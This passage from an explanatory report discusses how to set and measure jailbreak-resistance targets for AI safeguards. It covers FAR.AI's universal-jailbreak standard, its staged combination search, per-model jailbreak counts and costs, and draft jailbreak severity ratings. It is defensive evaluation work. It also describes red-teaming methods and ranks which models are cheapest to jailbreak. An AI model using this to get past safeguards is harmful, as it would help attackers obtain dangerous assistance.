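If none of this is enough, the bank can restrict the service. It could remove the assistant's ability to move money, or offer some functions only to customers whose identity it has checked. Similarly, Anthropic expects to block penetration testing in Fable 5 until it can limit access to people it trusts.

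Lowering the target should be the last resort and needs a written reason. One good reason to lower a minimum b is that the attacks that pass the filter don't work on the bank's current model, though this holds only until the bank changes the model. The filter's failure to reach 99% is not a good reason, because it only restates the problem.

### Why production counts cannot replace a test

A filter in daily use produces a block count without extra work, but the count can't replace a test result because it mixes blocked attacks with false alarms, and nobody has labelled the traffic to tell them apart. Suppose the bank's filter blocks 6,000 of a million requests. Both columns below fit that count.

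| | Few attacks | Many attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks among the requests | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Attacks blocked | 900 | 5,500 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 5,100 | 500 |
| Block rate, b | 90% | 55% |
| Benign block rate, f | 0.51% | 0.05% |

Reading a sample of the blocked requests would distinguish the two cases, because 15% of them are attacks in the first case and 92% in the second. But the sample wouldn't give b, which also depends on the attacks that the filter missed. In the first case, 100 of the 994,000 requests that passed are attacks, so a reader would have to go through about 10,000 requests to find one. The reader might also overlook it, since a disguised attack can fool people too.

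ASR is even harder to measure. The bank would have to know which attacks succeeded, and successful attackers seldom report it. Attackers also retry, so one person who sends the same blocked text 1,000 times adds 1,000 attacks to the count.

Production data is still useful for improving the test, because attacks that staff find in the logs can go into the next attack set.

#### When to measure again

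The bank should repeat the full test whenever it changes the model, the filter, the cut-off or the assistant's instructions. If the bank buys a model or filter as a service, the supplier may change it too. Anthropic, for example, says its classifiers might change in response to feedback.

The attack set also becomes outdated. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreak techniques instead of copying the prompts, because they expected developers to have patched the widely circulated ones. A system's results on old public prompts can therefore improve while it remains just as vulnerable to new wording.

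Replacing the whole set of attacks would make results impossible to compare over time. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, plans to review the attack types in its jailbreak benchmark periodically while keeping the benchmark's structure stable. A developer can similarly keep a fixed core of attacks and report results on newer ones separately.

### Limiting the worst attack instead of the average

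Two systems can have the same ASR and very different weaknesses. Suppose a tester tries 100 jailbreak techniques on 100 harmful requests each. Every technique works on just one request against the first system. Against the second, 99 techniques never work and one works on all 100 requests. ASR is 1% in both cases, but anyone who learns the one successful technique can get the second system to comply with any of the requests.

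FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with their leaderboard in July 2026, is meant to catch the second kind of weakness. It is based on universal jailbreaks rather than an average. A jailbreak technique is universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Under the standard, a developer's safeguards should be strong enough that no known or easily discovered combination of common techniques reliably gets harmful help.

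The test started from 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. Software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500. Running all of them on 360 requests would have been impractical, so the researchers tested in stages. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain and continued only if it worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining combinations on another 24 requests, again requiring success on at least half, before running those that passed on all 72 requests in the domain. To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to work on at least 54 of the 72.

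| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to come from judging errors or sampling. But the test covers the guarded system as a whole, so it doesn't show whether filters or the models' own training protected Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences, which is plausible, but they report no run without the filters.

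Results can improve in one domain without improving in others. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A single ASR for all domains could have hidden this difference, so a target that covers several serious harms should have a limit for each.

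#### What the dollar figures measure

The costs in the table for Grok and Gemini are simple averages, the money spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who wants only one. This attacker tries combinations in random order, drops those that fail a first test on eight requests, and runs the rest on 103 requests in total to make sure they are reliable. The cost is roughly

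price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one succeeds

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and a fifth of all combinations survive the first test. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 attempts per combination, for $2.70. If one combination in 50 is universal, finding it costs about $135. The full formula gives a higher cost when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because they represent fewer separate weaknesses.

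This cost model gives $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found nothing on either system. If the attacker skips the first test, the ranges rise to $719–$954 for Grok and about $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini. The systems rank in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

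The $14,200 figure, by contrast, is a lower bound on an average cost. None of the 1,000 random combinations was universal, so by the rule of three at most about 0.3% of such combinations are, and an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. A longer search without success would have raised the figure even if the models were no safer. A lucky attacker could also find a jailbreak much sooner than the average. Grok and Gemini have the same $14,200 lower bound for biology.

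#### How much does passing prove?

It is hard to fail the Minimal Standard. A technique that works on 53 of 72 requests doesn't count as a universal jailbreak, although it would be useful to most attackers. The judging also misses some successes, which makes failing even harder. If it missed 23.6% of successes for every technique, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. The large number of universal jailbreaks found on Grok suggests that the judging misses fewer successes when a technique works well, but some universal jailbreaks probably went uncounted.

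The standard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which Timm and colleagues consider especially effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This would exclude the weakest products, but Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee a secure model.

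The standard doesn't limit f either, so a model that refused every request would pass. Anyone who adopts it as a target should add a limit on f.

Another alternative to a plain ASR is MLCommons' "Resilience Gap", the drop in a system's safety score when it comes under attack. MLCommons reports that all 39 models it tested scored lower under attack. The gap shows how much jailbreaks add to the ordinary risk. It would make a poor target by itself, because a model that answers most harmful requests without any jailbreak starts with a low safety score and so can have a small gap.

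### Rating the harm of each jailbreak

A limit on universal jailbreaks still treats a technique that gets an attacker advice available through a search engine the same as one that gets him expert help. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework to make this distinction in cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft in the meantime.

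The framework has four factors, each scored from 0 to 3.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools and models offer | About as much as from a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort |
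| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and discovery measure likelihood. The four together give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain affects the rating most, because a jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if it adds nothing to what they can already do.

Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July. In its version, a jailbreak that provides no capability gain gets the lowest of five levels, regardless of its other scores. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. For example, they might raise it if a narrow and unreliable technique had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

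These ratings apply to a jailbreak that has already worked, so they can't replace ASR or b. They can add a condition to a target, such as "no known jailbreak rated high or critical may remain open". The bank's assistant passed with three successful attacks in 1,000, but under this condition it would fail if one of the three was a reusable technique for serious attacks.

Another weakness of a target based on these ratings is that a developer can meet it without improving anything, because other tools catch up. Both scales measure capability gain against whatever else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. One company's poorly protected model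 could even lower the rating of a jailbreak against another company's model, since the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Measuring gain this way is still sensible for deciding what to fix first.

The ratings also can't measure what an attacker could do inside a particular product. Business Standard reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. By that standard, the same jailbreak is more serious in a bank's assistant that can transfer money than in one that only answers questions.

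### When one success could be catastrophic

If attackers make 50,000 attempts a year, an ASR of 1% means about 500 successes. A company might accept this when the worst result is an embarrassing answer, but it is much harder to accept when one answer could help someone build a weapon that kills thousands.

One objection to a numerical limit in such cases is that ASR averages over attacks chosen by the tester, while a real attacker needs only one that works and can then reuse or share it. Very low limits are also almost impossible to verify. To show that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need to run about 300,000 independent attacks without a success. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, but it made them from 67 building blocks, so they amount to far fewer than 300,000 independent attacks. Even with a reliable rate, the developer can't estimate the harm without also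 knowing how many attempts attackers will make and how much damage a success would do.

No current system seems able to meet a target that allows no jailbreaks, though such a target would avoid the awkward number. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that the team found jailbreaks in every system it examined. On some models, the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Both the old and the new versions would have failed a target of no jailbreaks, so the result would not have shown this large improvement.

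A lower success rate can also protect people even if a determined attacker eventually gets an answer. Davies is mainly concerned with harmful projects that require many exchanges with a model. Suppose a project needs 20 answers and every attempt has the same independent chance of success. With a jailbreak that works 75% of the time, the attacker needs about 27 attempts on average. At a success rate of 1%, he needs about 2,000, and each failure gives the developer a chance to notice him and close his account. FAR.AI's announcement similarly describes an attacker trying to find a weak model before his attempts attract attention. The protection disappears if he can practise unobserved or if another company's model gives him the answers.

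A numerical limit is therefore much more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. A developer who can't keep ASR below 1% on known attacks has a good reason not to release the system. A developer who meets this limit still needs evidence that skilled testers, using adaptive attacks and a stated budget, found no universal jailbreak in any of the catastrophic domains. If the testers do find one, the developer shouldn't use a low average ASR to justify release.

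The target should also set a deadline for fixing jailbreaks discovered after release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. A deadline does little good without reports, so a developer also needs a channel for receiving them. Anthropic has opened one for Fable 5, where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks for review.
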